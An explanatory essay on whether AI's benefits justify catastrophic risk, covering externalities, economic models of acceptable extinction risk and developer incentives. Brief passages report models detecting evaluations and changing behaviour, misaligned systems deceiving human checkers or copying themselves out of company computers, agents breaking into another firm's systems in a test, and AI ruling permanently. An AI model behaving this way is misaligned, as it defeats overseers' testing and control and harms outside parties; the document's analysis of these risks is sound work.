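# The benefits of advanced AI and the risk of catastrophe without safety guarantees

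## What is the argument, and what do its terms mean?

Advanced AI means AI systems capable enough that their failure or misuse could cause society-wide harm. The companies that build these systems expect large gains from them in medicine, science and ordinary business. Some of their chief executives have also signed a public statement that ranks the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Nobody yet has a technical method that ensures the most capable systems do only what people intend. Some economists and AI researchers see an incentive problem in which a company can take a gamble on everyone's behalf that everyone would turn down if asked.

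Suppose a company has just finished training a new AI system. Early trials suggest that it could shorten the search for new drugs and do much of a laboratory's routine work. The company's testers have asked it thousands of questions and counted the dangerous answers. They have also hired skilled outsiders to provoke the worst behaviour they could, which is called red-teaming. Neither test found a reason to withhold the system. But when the board asks how likely its release is to end in disaster, nobody at the company can give a defensible estimate, or even an upper bound.

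More testing would not easily supply a safety guarantee. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, a research plan for the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), explains that a test can prove a fault exists, but a clean result gives very little confidence about the questions nobody thought to ask. Users also embed released models in software that calls them repeatedly, in far more arrangements than any tester could try. Dalrymple's *Mathematics for Safe AI*, an earlier ARIA document, gives a small example from the board game Go. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, beat programs that play well above human level by learning to use a ring-shaped pattern of stones that the programs fail to recognise as being in danger. According to the press release in AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, some models can also tell an evaluation from real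 use and change their behaviour to suit.

The company could wait, but then the drugs would arrive later and patients would suffer from the delay. Governments face a similar problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which draws on over 100 independent experts, calls this the "evidence dilemma": policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to harm.

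### The argument in seven premises

Written out in full, the argument has seven steps. A condition that would make it false follows each one.

1. Deployment of advanced AI brings large benefits. *False if* the gains prove small, or if weaker and safer systems could deliver most of them.
2. Without a safety guarantee, deployment carries some chance of catastrophe. *False if* these systems cannot do harm beyond repair, or if the chance is too slight to weigh against the benefits.
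3. The developer receives part of the gain and bears only a small part of the loss. *False if* courts, customers, insurers or its own staff make the developer count the whole loss beforehand.
4. So some developers deploy when society would refuse. *False if* regulators stop them, or if every company able to build such systems gives harm to strangers its full weight.
5. Responsible developers must then add to the risk by deploying too, or forgo the benefits. *False if* a developer that waits loses little, or if developers can agree to wait together.
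6. A safety guarantee would remove that choice. *False if* reckless developers ignore it, or if the danger comes from something the guarantee does not cover.
7. Developers can obtain guarantees at a bearable cost. *False if* nobody can produce them for the most capable systems, or if they arrive too late or spoil the product.

Someone can accept the first five and reject the last two, agreeing that there is a problem but doubting that proofs will solve it.

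The benefits and the danger both come from capability. Dalrymple starts from the belief that future systems will be powerful enough either to enhance or to threaten civilisation on a global scale. So a critic who thinks the danger is exaggerated because the systems will remain weak must also expect smaller benefits. But the two are only loosely linked, since a narrow system that predicts the shapes of proteins can be very useful to medicine without being much of a threat to anyone.

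The best-known case against the second premise is probably the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. The essay argues that AI may well turn out like earlier technologies, with familiar downsides such as inequality, and that societies should address catastrophic risks mainly by building resilience. If it is right, drastic measures based on the difficulty of controlling superintelligent AI would make matters much worse, and a rule of "no deployment without a guarantee" would hold back benefits while adding little safety. However, the essay does not claim that the chance of catastrophe is zero, and the second premise requires only a chance worth worrying about.

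An example with invented numbers illustrates the third and fourth premises. Suppose that deploying a system is worth £100 billion to the world, of which the company keeps £20 billion. A catastrophe would cost the world £50 trillion, but the company can lose no more than everything it owns, say £500 billion. The world's expected gain exceeds its expected loss only if the chance of catastrophe is below 0.2% (100 billion divided by 50 trillion). For the company, the threshold is 4% (20 billion divided by 500 billion). If the chance is 1%, the company deploys the system because its expected loss is £5 billion and its gain is £20 billion, although the world's expected loss is £500 billion and its gain is only £100 billion.

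Real catastrophes have no agreed monetary value, and a higher value only widens the gap. The example also shows why an upper limit on the probability would be so useful. If someone could show that the probability was below 0.2%, the company and the world would want the same thing.

Even the people who want guarantees hold the seventh premise only tentatively. Dalrymple reports that most of the field considers quantitative guarantees either impossible or impracticable, and he set up his programme to challenge that opinion. His standard for an acceptable burden was that the work should take less than 15 years and yield, along the way, more than 5% of the value that unconstrained AI could produce. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) weighed approaches with stronger theoretical guarantees against rougher ones that would be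 ready sooner. They mostly chose the rougher ones because they think very powerful systems could plausibly exist by 2030.

### The main terms

Deployment means putting a system to real use, whether through public release, limited access or use inside the developer's own company. Internal use is easy to overlook because it can happen without any customer or regulator knowing. For example, a company that uses a system to write its own software has deployed that system, even if it never sells it.

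A catastrophe is harm too large for anyone to repair or compensate afterwards, from mass death or lasting loss of human control to extinction. Most industries learn about safety by watching products fail and fixing them. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, point out that consumers could judge AI systems the same way, by tracking failures after release. But this "wait and see" approach doesn't work for failures that nobody can reverse.

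An externality is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on people other than the one who decides on it. Askell and her co-authors give the example of Volkswagen's 2018 recall of more than 8,000 cars over a possible brake fault. A driver who buys such a car at least chose the brand, but a pedestrian in front of it had no part in the sale. Companies tend to spend too little on preventing harm to people like the pedestrian, because that harm does not reliably lead to lost sales or damages. Askell and her co-authors acknowledge that a large enough AI disaster would also harm the developer and its customers, so it is not purely an externality. They add that companies may still give such a disaster too little weight, because a company cannot lose more than it is able to pay.

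A reckless developer is one that deploys when it expects to gain, even though the expected effect on society as a whole is bad. The company in the example above is reckless at every probability between 0.2% and 4%, even if its managers are decent people who have calculated correctly. A responsible developer wants to deploy only if the expected effect on everyone is good. Askell and colleagues use a slightly different test with two parts: most people would have to find the level of risk tolerable and the evidence for that level acceptable. The company with the clean test results might well pass the first part, but it fails the second because it has no way to show that its level of risk is tolerable.

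Once a reckless developer is about to deploy, a responsible one can no longer keep the world safe by holding back. Holding back may only mean that everybody uses the more careless company's system. "The expected effect on everyone is good" can then become true of a deployment that would have been indefensible a year earlier.

### Accident, misuse and society-wide damage

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, accepted the categories of accident, in which a system does something nobody intended, and misuse, in which a person uses it to do harm, but argued that these leave out structural risk. A technology can change the situation in which people act so that sensible people make dangerous choices, even when every machine works as designed. They give the example of European railways before 1914. Interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise their armies quickly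 and completely or not at all, and some historians hold that this helped to cause the First World War and to widen it. The equivalent for AI is damage to society from the combined effect of many deployments, none of which has malfunctioned or been used by a criminal.

The division has since become standard. The 2026 international report sorts risks into malfunctions, malicious use and systemic risks from widespread deployment, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. Shah and colleagues further split accidents into mistakes and misalignment. In a mistake, the system does not know that its output will cause harm, as when an AI agent running a power grid overloads a line that needs maintenance. In misalignment, the system knowingly acts against its developer's intent, for example by giving answers that it knows are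 wrong but that will convince a human checker. They also warn that real cases mix the categories. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it copy itself out of the company's computers.

Recklessness complicates the distinction between accident and misuse. In early 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a person, and commentators at first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim in time to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive. Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the case to show how incentives produce what looks like a technical failure. The crash counts as an accident because nobody meant to hurt anyone, but it was not simply bad luck. Commenters on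 the online forum post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* disagree about how to classify such cases. One places negligence between accident and misuse. Rohin Shah replies that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing for them. Shah's usage is more convenient for the argument about reckless developers because "accident" then describes the event and leaves open whose fault it was.

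The distinction matters most for the sixth premise. A guarantee that a system will stay within limits is mainly a defence against accidents. It does less against misuse, because a method for making a system do exactly what it is instructed to do is also useful to someone who wants to do harm. Dalrymple expected that the machine-learning work in his own programme, if it succeeded, would make accidents less likely but misuse substantially easier, so he wanted it done in secret. Society-wide damage is harder still to prevent this way, since many systems could each stay within their limits and together put many professions out of work. Shah and colleagues leave structural risks out of their plan because these often call for new norms or institutions, which no single developer can supply.

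### Where the argument comes from

The oldest part of the argument comes from the British economist Arthur Cecil Pigou. More than a century ago, he saw that a factory's accounts left out the damage its smoke did to neighbours, so the cost of production to the owner could differ widely from the cost to society. In September 2026, a columnist in The National applied the idea to AI companies, but noted that the full cost of advanced AI may become known only after deployment, whereas people could see factory smoke, trace it to a chimney and eventually put a price on the damage.

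Askell and two colleagues, all then at OpenAI, added competition to the argument. If one company spends less on safety in order to move faster, its rivals become less likely to finish first, which gives them a reason to cut their own safety spending. All of them can end up with riskier products and about the same positions in the race. Askell and colleagues examined pessimistic scenarios in which being first brings at least a moderate advantage, and conceded that late entrants to a market often do better. They also treated companies as if they cared only about profit, though they did not believe this. They proposed cooperation through shared research, more outside oversight and better standards.

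Other researchers working on verified AI and provably safe systems had already suggested that mathematics might make AI safe, and ARIA took up the idea in 2023. In *Mathematics for Safe AI*, which cites some of their papers, Dalrymple proposed that scientific models of the world, combined with mathematical proofs about how an AI system behaves in them, could deliver AI's benefits without the harm. He conceded that formally verifying fully general AI may be impossible, and hoped instead to certify solutions to particular ambitious tasks. The programme that followed in 2024 aimed to show that such systems could make money, and so persuade the world to deploy powerful AI only with safeguards of this kind.

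That hope has since shrunk. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that every frontier model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he expected, and that ARIA had dropped its plan for a dedicated machine-learning team. In the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann moves the £18 million once meant for that team into tools for mathematical modelling and proof. She also writes that timely international agreement on the safeguards has become less likely, and turns the programme towards making society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity. None of this shows that guarantees are unobtainable, and ARIA is spending more on the tools for producing them. But it has largely stopped expecting the world to agree in time to require them, which weakens the sixth premise more than the seventh.

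Others have focused on the collective side of the problem. Bengio (2025) argues in *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* that the catastrophic risks are global and that societies should manage the technology accordingly. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* for independent safety evaluators, common standards and international cooperation. The National reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed calls for greater oversight. The columnist's explanation, that common rules protect each company from bearing the burden of restraint alone, is close to the fifth premise.

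## How large a risk of catastrophe would the benefits justify?

In the invented example where the world should accept a risk below 0.2%, a catastrophe would cost £50 trillion. Extinction has no market price, so economists instead imagine a single decision-maker who counts everyone's gains and losses, has no rivals and keeps none of the profit. They then work out how much risk she should take.

### Growth against extinction

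Much of the later work refers to a model by Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; journal version 2024), he imagines an AI that makes everyone's consumption grow by 10% a year while it runs, compared with an American average of about 2% over the past 150 years. Each year it runs, the AI also has a fixed chance of killing everyone, and the decision-maker has to choose when to switch it off.

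To compare income with lives, Jones measures both in years of consumption. US policymakers value an average life at around $10 million. For a 40-year-old with 40 years left, that makes a year of life worth about $250,000, or roughly six times what an average American consumes in a year. Running the AI for one more year is then worthwhile as long as

δ × v < g

where δ is the yearly chance of extinction, v is the value of a year of life in years of consumption, and g is the growth that the AI brings. If the chance is 1%, the expected loss is 6% of a year's consumption and the gain is 10%, so the AI should run. If the chance is 2%, the expected loss is 12% and nobody should switch it on. Jones admits that he made both probabilities up.

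How long the AI should run depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. As people get richer, another dollar does less for them, so they would give up more dollars for another year of life. At a 1% annual risk, the AI should stop once a year of life is worth ten years of consumption, up from six, because the gain then equals the expected loss (v = g/δ = 10). Economists measure how quickly extra consumption loses value with a number called γ (gamma). When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing. The value of a year of life then rises so slowly that consumption must grow 55-fold before the AI should stop. That takes 40 years, over which the chance of extinction adds up to about one in three.

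When γ is 2, wellbeing has an upper limit however much people consume, and the AI should run for only four and a half years, in which consumption rises by 57% and the total risk reaches 4%. When γ is 3, it should run for less than two and a half years, at a total risk of 2%. Much of the economics literature uses values above 1, and Jones himself finds some implications of γ = 1 unappealing. The one-in-three gamble results mostly from the convenient assumption that γ is 1.

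### Why longer lives change the answer

In a second model, Jones lets the AI reduce deaths as well as raise incomes. The decision-maker now chooses only whether to switch the AI on, and the whole risk of extinction falls at that moment. Jones adds up the wellbeing of everyone alive in each future year, giving later years somewhat less weight. If U stands for this total, the highest acceptable risk is

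δ* = 1 − U(without AI) / U(with AI)

With γ at 2 and his other assumptions, the total without AI is 325 in arbitrary units. An AI that raises growth to 10% brings the total to 341.7, which gives a cut-off of 4.9%. Even infinite consumption would raise the total only to 350 and the cut-off to 7.1%. If the AI also halves the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, so that people live for 200 years on average instead of 100, the total rises to 458 and the cut-off to 29%. Longer lives can raise the total above 350 because the ceiling applies only to what people can gain from consumption in any one year.

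| γ | 10% growth, same death rate | 10% growth, half the death rate | Infinite consumption, same death rate | Infinite consumption, half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

The high cut-offs for longer lives depend on the model's assumption that the death rate stays at 1% forever without the risky AI. If a narrower, harmless system could halve that rate, the total without the risky AI would be 438 instead of 325, and by the same formula the acceptable risk would fall from 29% to about 4%. The acceptable risk therefore depends heavily on whether the most dangerous systems are the only way to get the medical gains.

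Jones leaves out the option of waiting until the AI is safer. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, extended the model to include pauses. He later found that an error in his code had made it return suboptimal answers. With the error corrected, the optimal pause is longer than zero in some cases.

### How much to spend on lowering the risk

A decision-maker who expects AI to arrive anyway can still pay to make it safer. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than the average American produces in a year.

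How much of that sum to spend depends on how much safety the money buys. Jones's rule for the best share of income, s, is

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness here means the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. With cautious values of 0.01 for effectiveness, 1% for the risk and 180 years of consumption for the value of a remaining life, the right-hand side is 1.8%, so the best share is a little under 2% of GDP.

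Jones's full model gives a much higher figure. It assumes that money can remove at most half of the 1% risk, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The figure falls to 8.3% if the starting risk is only 0.5%, and to 5.9% if money can remove only a fifth of the risk. Jones then ran ten million simulations with different values for the risk, the effectiveness of spending, the value of life and the time available. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. In about two-thirds of the runs it was best to spend at least 1%, but in a third it was best to spend nothing, because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it.

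Nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research lowers the chance of extinction, and Jones spreads his guesses evenly across almost the whole possible range. The 8.1% is therefore a weak guide to how much to spend. His more modest conclusion, that the world is very likely spending too little, requires only that the risk be near 1% and that research have more than a negligible effect on it.

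### Waiting while harms are still unknown

So far the decision-maker has known the size of the risk. If she doesn't, waiting may also let her learn whether the technology is dangerous before she commits to it. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman made this argument in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). As Jones summarises their result, it can be best to delay adopting a technology with large benefits and large costs if the costs are hard to reverse.

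But people also learn about a technology by using it. Joshua Gans studies this kind of learning in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2025), whereas in Acemoglu and Lensman's model knowledge comes with time. If some harms show up only in use, a delay also postpones their discovery, which weakens the case for going slowly.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, combine the two. In their model, a technology is either good or bad for society, and a company decides how far to scale it up in each period. Both time and scale bring new evidence, but the company cannot undo a step. The company is also more willing to take risks than society is, because it keeps more of the gains or bears less of the harm. They propose an adaptive speed limit, under which a regulator caps the technology's scale in each period, adjusts the cap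 as evidence comes in, and charges the company nothing for staying below it.

They prove that no other rule has a better worst case across everything the company might know or want. If the company knows no more than the regulator, the regulator's best option is to choose the path itself, and the cap follows that path. If the company knows more, it may stay below the cap because it has seen a bad sign. Society is more cautious than the company, so it would also hold back if it saw that sign. The company's private knowledge can therefore only improve on the regulator's plan. They also show that, among rules with this guarantee, the speed limit is the only one the regulator would never have reason to abandon halfway.

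The proof addresses the regulator's ignorance about the company more than its ignorance about the technology. To set the first cap, the regulator still needs to estimate how likely the technology is to be bad. Learning from use also works only for harms that first appear at a small scale. Koh and Sanguanmoo think, with hindsight, that a 2023 open letter calling for a pause was premature, because people have since learned a lot from more powerful systems without those systems causing significant harm. That experience is good evidence about harms that grow gradually, but much weaker evidence about a failure that comes without warning.

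### The deaths that delay causes

About 170,000 people die every day, many of them from diseases that a very capable AI might learn to cure. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) therefore compares building superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, not to Russian roulette. The philosopher's 2014 book *Superintelligence* warned of existential catastrophe, but here he deliberately counts only the interests of people who are already alive.

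He assumes that they have 40 years left on average. A successful superintelligence would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching now beats never launching whenever

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97%. This threshold is sensitive to the assumptions. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, it would be 33%. If people cared a little less about each later year, at the 3% annual discount rate that Bostrom uses elsewhere in the paper, it would be about 44% even with the full 1,400 years.

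In practice the decision-maker can also launch later. Each year of waiting gives safety researchers more time, but about 2.5% of the people alive at the start of it die. Bostrom's best delay is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

where p₀ is the risk of catastrophe today, r is the rate at which safety work shrinks it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. Take a starting risk of 20%. If researchers remove a fifth of the remaining risk each year, the formula gives a delay of just over three years and a launch at a risk of about 10%. If they remove half of it each year, the best delay is two and a half years and the risk at launch is 3%. If they remove only a tenth, the delay is eight months and the risk is still almost 19%, since further waiting would achieve so little.

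In the first of these cases, another ten years of work would reduce the risk from 10% to about 1%. Launching is still better according to the formula, because more than a fifth of the people alive would die of other causes in that time.

Bostrom then makes the model more realistic. He expects researchers to progress fastest just after the system is built, when they can study it directly. Under many of his settings, the best policy is to develop the system quickly and then pause for a few months or years before full deployment, or in his words "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also adds safety tests, so that the decision-maker launches early if the system keeps passing and waits if it keeps failing. The tests in this version are weak, because a system with a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe passes each one four times out of five.

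The results also assume that death rates fall as soon as the launch succeeds. Bostrom says that new medicines developed with weaker AI systems would need long trials and more time to reach the whole world. If medicines faced the same delays after a successful launch, hurrying would save fewer lives than the model implies. He also warns that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. For example, a pause could drive the work into secret or military programmes, or turn into a permanent ban.

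### When faster progress lowers the total risk

Delay can also lead to deaths if the world already faces a danger that new technology would remove. Goff (2025) explains that economists distinguish state risks, which continue for as long as the world stays at a given level of technology, from transition risks, which come from introducing something new and disappear once it is established. Suppose that existing weapons carry a 0.1% chance of catastrophe each year until better defences arrive. The total risk is almost 10% if the defences take 100 years and about 5% if they take 50.

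Aschenbrenner and Trammell (2024) build on this in *Existential Risk and Growth*. Faster progress shortens the time the world spends at each dangerous level of technology. It also makes people richer, and so more willing to give up consumption for safety. The yearly risk may therefore rise and then fall, and faster growth brings the safer period forward. In the 2025 version, they conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high.

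In a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), they allow that growth can be too fast if doing risky experiments faster makes them more dangerous. If each experiment is exactly as dangerous as before, bringing them forward leaves the total transition risk unchanged. David Thorstad objected to Aschenbrenner's first version of the model, from 2020. According to a forum *Summary* of his paper, that version ties the danger to how much people consume, but the most worrying risks plausibly come from technology itself, so greater wealth might not reduce them.

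The first deployment of a superintelligence would pose mostly a transition risk. Hurrying it could still lower the total risk, but only if the system later removed some other large danger and hurrying did not make the launch itself much less safe. The second condition fails if engineers cut corners under time pressure, as Uber's did.

### What future generations change

Jones already counts future people in his first paper, though at a discount. When he lowers the discount and γ is 2, the risk worth taking for infinite consumption falls from 7.1% to 3.1%. As the discount approaches zero, so does the acceptable risk, because the gain is limited while extinction would destroy an endless future. But if the AI also halves the death rate, lowering the discount raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, since every later generation would also live longer.

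Such a high figure again depends on nobody ever finding another way to halve the death rate, which is hard to believe over several centuries. If a safer method arrived even 200 years later, the risky AI would have brought a temporary benefit at the risk of a permanent loss. A decision-maker who hardly discounted the future would accept almost no risk for that benefit.

Counting future people has a clearer effect on safety spending. When Jones includes as many future people as are alive today, optimal spending rises from 15.8% of GDP to 29.5%.

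Bostrom left out future generations, and he says in a note to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he might never do that analysis. Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021) gives an idea of how much including them could matter. In this simpler model, someone who cares only about humanity's survival should keep waiting while each year of safety work removes more risk than other threats add. If those threats carry a 0.1% chance of extinction per year, and the risk from AI again starts at 20% and falls by a fifth annually, the best delay is 17 years instead of three, and the risk at launch is below 0.5% instead of 10%. The delay is longer because ordinary deaths, which do not threaten the species, no longer count as a reason to hurry.

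Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument already concerns long-run survival, so counting future people strengthens it wherever speed lowers the total risk. Counting them also strengthens the case for a low initial speed limit, because an irreversible mistake is worse when it affects everyone who would have lived later.

### The missing probability

To use any of these cut-offs, a decision-maker needs an estimate of the actual risk. Jones cites a 2024 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of more than 2,500 researchers who had published in leading AI outlets. The respondents' median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, and the mean was above 10%. Jones's starting value of 1% is deliberately low. At the other extreme, Bostrom reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares regard disaster as almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence. Jones also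 lists the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among those who have warned of potentially catastrophic outcomes, though a warning alone can't be compared with a cut-off.

Estimates this far apart do not settle whether the benefits justify the risk. When γ is 2, a 5% risk is just above the most that faster growth alone would justify in Jones's model, and far below what longer lives would justify. His first model is even more sensitive to the level of risk. When γ is 1, the best choice in that model is to run the AI for 40 years if the yearly risk is 1%, but never to switch it on if the yearly risk is 2%.

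Some critics reject such numbers altogether. Two writers in Breakthrough Journal, who say they have no special expertise in AI, argue for examining the actual routes to disaster. They expect these to look much like older dangers, such as criminals or governments misusing a powerful tool. They see no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercially released models with reasonable safeguards, and point out that the high-profile incidents happened in tests. In one test, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, after OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards. The missing safeguards are a fair reason not to read the incident as a machine acting on its own wishes, but the harm still reached an outside company. The writers also agree that a nuclear war started with AI's help would be unthinkable even if it left survivors, so they mainly object to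 talk of extinction.

Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, questions a different step, the one from misalignment to disaster. An AI that cares nothing for people might still keep them alive and productive, because it could then take part of what they make every year. In Thompson's model, the worst outcome occurs only if people cannot punish the AI, they cannot escape to a rival AI, and the AI ignores the future. This may be a reason to lower estimates of the probability of extinction. It is a weaker reason to lower estimates of the probability of catastrophe, because one of the milder outcomes is permanent rule by an AI that behaves like a rational autocrat, which would be a lasting loss of human control.

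Expected value can still expose an inconsistent position. Someone who accepts Jones's second model with γ at 2, expects no gain in lifespan and wants to deploy must believe that the risk is below 4.9%, and others can ask why. Refusing to calculate doesn't avoid the problem, because waiting also implies a judgement about the odds. But the method can't establish how large the risk is. For the version with safety tests, Bostrom gives equal weight to seven possible risks between 1% and 99%, which makes the average 50%. That is a reasonable way to represent ignorance in a model, but it isn't evidence that the risk is near 50%. The calculation alone can't supply the kind of evidence that Askell and colleagues ask for, but a justified upper limit on the risk would if it were below the cut-off.

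### Who may accept a risk for everyone

Even a well-founded figure for acceptable risk would not settle who has the right to act on it. Unlike Bostrom's patient, who decides about his own operation, whoever launches a superintelligence decides for billions of people who have not agreed. Some of those deciding could also gain more than others from success, since, as Bostrom acknowledges, the people directly involved might receive profits and glory.

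People would not all choose the same risk for themselves. In Jones's model, the poor should be more willing to gamble than the rich, because extra consumption is worth more to them. Bostrom expects the old and the sick to favour an earlier launch than the young and healthy, who have more time to wait for better odds. Actual opinions need not follow this pattern. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström gives his age as 58 and says he worries about dying in an AI disaster before he reaches 65, yet he finds Bostrom's position abhorrent in present circumstances.

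Adding everyone's interests together also hides the difference between risking extinction and certainly losing part of the population, which matters to many people. Jones's model treats a 10% chance of human extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, because each individual faces the same chance of dying. He concedes that many would see extinction as worse, and that this could justify lower cut-offs. Bostrom's simple model has the same feature. Because it uses only average life expectancy, the certain death of 90% of humanity would pass his test if the other 10% lived for another 1,400 years. Few people would accept that bargain on behalf of others. A critic in the forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that the calculation assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems. The reply was that counting only existing people is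 worth studying separately because it is one part of a more plausible view.

Requiring everyone's consent would be unworkable, since a single objector could block any new technology. It would also be one-sided, because people who die during the delay have not consented to it. Governments already impose some risks without asking each person, and US agencies use the $10 million value of life when they write safety rules. But those rules mostly deal with small risks to individuals, and a government can repeal a rule that turns out badly. Jones goes much further by applying the same figure to the death of everyone at once.

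None of these models is based on a survey of how much risk of catastrophe the public would accept. Asking people could make a difference. Bostrom cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The people who made decisions for the patients consistently underestimated how much they wanted to keep that time. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave the choice of a speed limit, and of who should set it, to democratic deliberation.

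## Who receives the gains, and who bears the losses?

Public deliberation would at least involve the people exposed to the danger. In practice, the company that built a system usually decides whether to deploy it. In the earlier example of a £50 trillion catastrophe, such a company would accept a risk of up to 4%, while society should accept no more than 0.2%. The gap depends on how much of the benefit and the loss falls to the company.

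### Two thresholds

Let B be the total benefit of deploying a system, L the total loss if the system causes a catastrophe, and p the chance that it does. Society gains on average if

B > pL, or p < B/L

The developer receives a share s of the benefit and bears a share r of the loss. It gains on average if

sB > rpL, or p < (s/r) × (B/L)

The developer therefore tolerates s/r times as much risk as society should. A developer that keeps only 1% of the benefit makes the right choice for society if it bears 1% of the loss.

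Suppose the benefit B is $2 trillion and the loss L is $100 trillion. The developer keeps 10% of the benefit, or $200 billion, and can lose at most its own value of $1 trillion, which is 1% of the loss. Society should refuse any risk above 2%, but the developer would accept a risk of up to 20%.

The formula assumes the benefits arrive whether or not the catastrophe happens. If a catastrophe would wipe them out, the limits fall to 1.96% for society and 16.7% for the developer.

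A company's own value makes a bigger difference. A start-up worth $10 billion with the same product could gain 20 times what it could lose, and would accept a 95% risk even on the stricter version of the formula. A developer worth $2 trillion would accept at most 10% on the simple version. That size is realistic, since media reports have put Anthropic's possible stock market value at between $1.5 trillion and $2 trillion, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*.

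A similar gap can arise even if nobody outside the industry gets hurt. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models companies that compete for a large prize and can work faster by skipping precautions, at the risk of a disaster that costs them the prize. If skipping precautions makes a company one and a half times as fast, the companies would do better as a group by all being careful once the risk exceeds a third. Without regulation, though, they tend to settle on careful work only when the risk exceeds about 78%. Racing causes this gap, whereas the gap between s and r would exist even for a company with no rivals.

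### How much of the benefit a developer keeps

The 10% in the example may be too high. In 2004 the economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators in the United States kept only about 2% of the value their innovations created between 1948 and 2001. Most of the rest went to customers through lower prices and better products.

Early figures for AI also suggest that developers receive a small share of the gains. Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson asked Americans how much they would have to be paid to give up generative AI for a month. The answers implied that users gained about $97 billion in 2024, compared with roughly $7 billion in revenue for the main developers. The first figure is rough because people find it hard to put a price on something they mostly get for free, and the second does not subtract the developers' costs.

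If the developer in the example kept 2% instead of 10%, it would gain $40 billion and accept a risk of up to 4%, still twice what society should accept. If the worst outcome would cost $10 trillion instead of $100 trillion, society should accept a risk of up to 20%, but the developer would still stop at 4% because it would lose everything it owns in either case. At a 2% share, this developer takes too much risk when the worst outcome would cost more than $50 trillion and too little when it would cost less.

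The same company can be too cautious with one product and not cautious enough with another. It might hold back a useful diagnostic tool because patients would get most of the benefit while the company would face the lawsuits, and then release a system that could escape human control. Evidence that a company is too cautious about ordinary products therefore does not show that it is cautious enough about catastrophe.

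AI developers may end up with a larger share of the gains than earlier innovators did. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* gives Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 as $16.3 billion. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the commentator thezvi, gives revenue for the third quarter alone as $16.8 billion, with an adjusted operating margin of 11%, or under $2 billion. Much of the money goes to the companies that supply computing power, to which Anthropic has promised roughly $800 billion by thezvi's count.

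However, investors are paying for future profits. If Anthropic is worth $2 trillion and will keep only 2% of the value it creates, it must create about $100 trillion, close to a year of world output. Otherwise, investors must expect it to keep much more than 2%. If a developer's share rose from 2% to 10%, the developer would tolerate five times as much risk, unless its possible losses also grew.

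### What the developer's own people would lose

If an AI system killed everyone, the people who built it would die too. They therefore stand to lose more than money, and nobody who expects near-certain extinction has a selfish reason to deploy the system.

But this protects other people only as a side effect. Take an employee whose shares would gain $1 million from a deployment and who values her own life at $10 million, the figure that US agencies use. She would accept up to a 10% risk of death. If the same figure applies to all eight billion people, extinction would cost $80,000 trillion, and a benefit of $2 trillion would justify a risk of only one in 40,000. The limit set by her fear of dying is therefore 4,000 times too high. Her limit falls to 2.5% if she cares about three relatives as much as about herself. An older colleague who hopes that AI will extend his life might accept more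 than 10%.

The developer's staff might also survive a catastrophe that does not cause human extinction, such as an attack on another continent. In that case, concern for their own safety would give them little reason to hold back.

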